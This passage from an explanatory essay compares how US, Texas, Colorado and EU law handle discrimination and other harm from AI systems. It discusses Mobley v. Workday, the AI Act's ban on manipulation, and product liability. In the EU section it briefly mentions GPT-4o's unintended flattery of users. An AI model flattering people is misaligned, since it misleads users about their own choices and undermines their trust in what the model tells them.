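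Some states are moving the other way. Illinois bans employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and New Jersey's rules on disparate impact cover automated hiring tools. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### Mobley v. Workday

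The best-known American test case is against a software company, Workday, rather than an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its recruitment platform without getting one. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue disparate impact claims, on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent.

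In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants to join his age claim, and more than 15,000 did. The claim was open to people who had applied through Workday since September 2020 at age 40 or older, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a notice from one of the firms representing them.

Workday has since lost two attempts to limit the case. Hill (2026) reports in *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* that Lin let disability claims and claims under California law proceed in June 2026. Workday then asked to appeal immediately against her ruling that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, not only employees, claim disparate impact. She refused, as Morse (2026) reports in *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*. That ruling is still open to challenge later, since two federal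 appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that applicants cannot bring such claims.

On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and not to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its argument. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three features at issue, that each employer switches them on and configures them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. The hearing on breaking up the group is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

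Under an effects test, the applicants don't have to prove what anyone at Workday intended, but they still have to show that the software scored or ranked them, and a rejected applicant usually sees only an email from the employer. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age claims out of its opinion, so even a court that agreed with it about race and sex could let the age claims continue.

### Texas and Colorado

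Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the Act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation.

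The delivery company would not be breaking this law. It would be if its managers had chosen the filter in order to exclude women, but existing law already prohibited that. The rejected woman could still bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII or Texas's older employment law, which the AI statute leaves in place. The new law therefore does not make unintended discrimination by software lawful, but it adds no protection against it.

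In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which people often present as the opposite of Texas's law. The 2024 Act, which never took effect, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended discrimination. The new law drops that duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments, as National Law Review explains in *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026).

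From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require companies to tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them. If a company decides against someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a review by someone with authority to overrule the system. Violations carry fines of up to $20,000 each, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

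These rights would help the rejected woman only a little. She would learn that software had marked her down, but her record is accurate, so she would have nothing to correct. A reviewer might reverse her rejection, but the other 599 women would each have to ask for a review too. Her letter would not mention that the filter had rejected 60% of women and 40% of men.

She could still sue under older discrimination law. The new statute splits liability for discrimination between developer and deployer by relative fault, and generally limits the developer's share to uses it intended or marketed, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Overhauls Its AI Law*. A developer that sold a tool for ranking applicants might escape liability if an employer used it to reject people automatically, even if the developer could easily have predicted this.

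Intent may also matter in how Colorado enforces the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and his department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement and that the department hasn't defined the phrase (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The complaint seems fair, and the people the law is meant to protect have the same reason to want a definition.

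### The European Union

European discrimination law already covers the delivery company's filter. Under the EU's equality directives, a neutral rule is *indirect discrimination* if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. The rejected woman would not have to prove intent. If she established facts that suggested discrimination, the company would have to show that it had not discriminated.

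The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Suppose a betting app learns to send a flattering message and a fake countdown to customers who have just lost money. Its developer wanted more bets and never thought about addiction. The ban could still apply, because a fake countdown is deceptive and, according to the Act's preamble, nobody has to intend the significant harm. By contrast, the Texas law's ban on manipulation applies only if someone intends to encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

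Intent still matters in the European ban, since one of the three listed techniques must be "purposefully" manipulative. It is unclear whether this would cover GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI did not want. The ban also requires significant harm, which would exclude most of what social media feeds do, such as showing people arguments they would rather not have read.

#### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

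The AI Act defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

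"Misuse" in the Act includes use that nobody intends to be harmful. If a hiring tool's instructions require employers to read every application, a busy manager who instead rejects everyone below a certain score is misusing it. The developer can't dismiss this risk by pointing to the manual, because such shortcuts are predictable.

This duty doesn't apply to hiring software yet. The Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, and its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. A law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The delay did not affect the ban on manipulation, which has applied since February 2025, or the older law on indirect discrimination.

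#### Defective software

A victim who wants compensation may have a better claim under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, which was uncertain under the 1985 directive it replaces. A person who suffers covered damage has to prove that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

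Under the directive, a product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the preamble includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The preamble's examples are lapses of concentration by people using machinery and the behaviour of children. A parent who misreads a confusing screen in a medication app would have a good argument that the app is defective. It is less clear that the directive covers malicious misuse, such as a stranger using an image generator to make a fake nude of a woman, even when that misuse was easy to predict.

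The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove her case, she may need to show only that a defect was likely. A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

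But the directive would not help the woman the delivery company rejected. It compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and loss of data that is never used for work. Lost wages count only if they result from such an injury, and according to the preamble, discrimination by itself doesn't trigger liability.

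### The case for judging intent

The simplest argument for judging intent is that people deserve fair notice of what they must not do. A manager knows whether she is trying to exclude women, but she may not know that a sensible-looking rule will have that effect. Gaps between groups can also have causes that an employer didn't create, such as who looks after elderly parents, and some will appear by chance. If a company makes 20 independent comparisons between equally successful groups, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>).

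The Office of Legal Counsel is more concerned about what employers do to avoid a lawsuit. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven's fire department gave a promotion exam on which White candidates did better than others. Fearing a disparate-impact claim, the city threw out the results. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. An employer can therefore face a choice between a lawsuit from the people who failed and one from those who passed. The office argues that this pressure leads employers to adopt racial quotas.

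These arguments are stronger against a rule that would make employers liable for any statistical gap than against the law Congress wrote. Executive Order 14281 describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ in certain circumstances. But under the law, an applicant has to identify the practice that caused the gap, and the employer can defend that practice. In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, accuses the president of fundamentally misunderstanding the law.

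Fair notice is also easier to give with software. The delivery company could have run the filter on last year's applications and counted how many women passed. If it had found a gap, it could have looked for a better filter before rejecting anyone, which would have avoided New Haven's problem of taking promotions away from people who had already earned them.

In the United States, Title VII also limits the remedies for unintentional discrimination. A court can order an employer to stop a practice that has an unjustified disparate impact and to pay lost wages, but it can award punitive damages only for intentional discrimination.

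### The case for judging effects

The rejected woman loses the same job whether or not anyone intended it. That alone doesn't prove the company should pay, since people suffer many losses that nobody is liable for. But the company chose the filter and benefits from it, and can change it far more easily than she can change her work history.

Intent is also very hard to prove inside an organisation. Establishing what Australian officials knew about Robodebt took a Royal Commission with powers to compel evidence. In an ordinary company, the developer may know about the gap without knowing how employers will use the software, and the personnel manager who uses it has never seen the figures. A training program set the filter's weight for career breaks, so there will be no email giving a person's reasons for it. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic commissioner, objected to the agency's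 new priorities partly because AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

The Office of Legal Counsel proposes a compromise in which statistics can help expose hidden intent but don't create liability on their own. This makes more sense for human recruiters than for software. If one recruiter rejects women far more often than his colleagues do, prejudice is a natural explanation. A model can reproduce the same gap from old records without anyone at the company being prejudiced, so the gap is much weaker evidence of intent. Under the compromise, replacing a recruiter with software would therefore give an employer some protection, even if the software rejected just as many women.

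### Harms that neither test reaches

The table simplifies the three kinds of law and ignores the exceptions in particular countries.

| Harm | Law that requires intent to discriminate | Law on disparate impact | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers choose a filter to keep women out | Covered, if the women can prove it | Covered, if it causes a gap the company can't justify | Not covered |
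| A filter excludes more women, and nobody meant it to | Not covered | Covered, unless the company can justify it | Not covered |
| A fraud screen flags the honest widow | Not covered | Covered only if it burdens a protected group more | Not covered, because she lost only money |
| A faulty medication app causes an overdose | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Pricing programs learn to charge drivers more | Not covered | Not covered, because drivers are not a protected group | Not covered |

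A law that requires proof of intent leaves out the reckless and the negligent, who cause much of the harm from everyday systems. It also leaves out deliberate discrimination when nobody can prove the intent.

Disparate-impact law compares groups, so it misses errors that affect each group at the same rate. If the delivery company's filter misread one CV in ten and rejected those applicants, it could still pass 50% of men and 50% of women, a ratio of 1, while hundreds of people missed out because of the error. The same is true of a fraud screen that falsely accuses men and women, or Black and White claimants, at the same rate. An operator can even correct a disparity by spreading the system's errors more equally.

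People in these gaps have to look for a different law. Lokken's family is relying on an insurance contract, and drivers may be able to use competition law if they find evidence of an agreement. Someone wronged by a public agency can challenge whether it had legal authority to act as it did. Robodebt's victims could argue that averaging their income did not establish a debt, without proving that officials meant to overcharge them or that the scheme hurt one group more than another.
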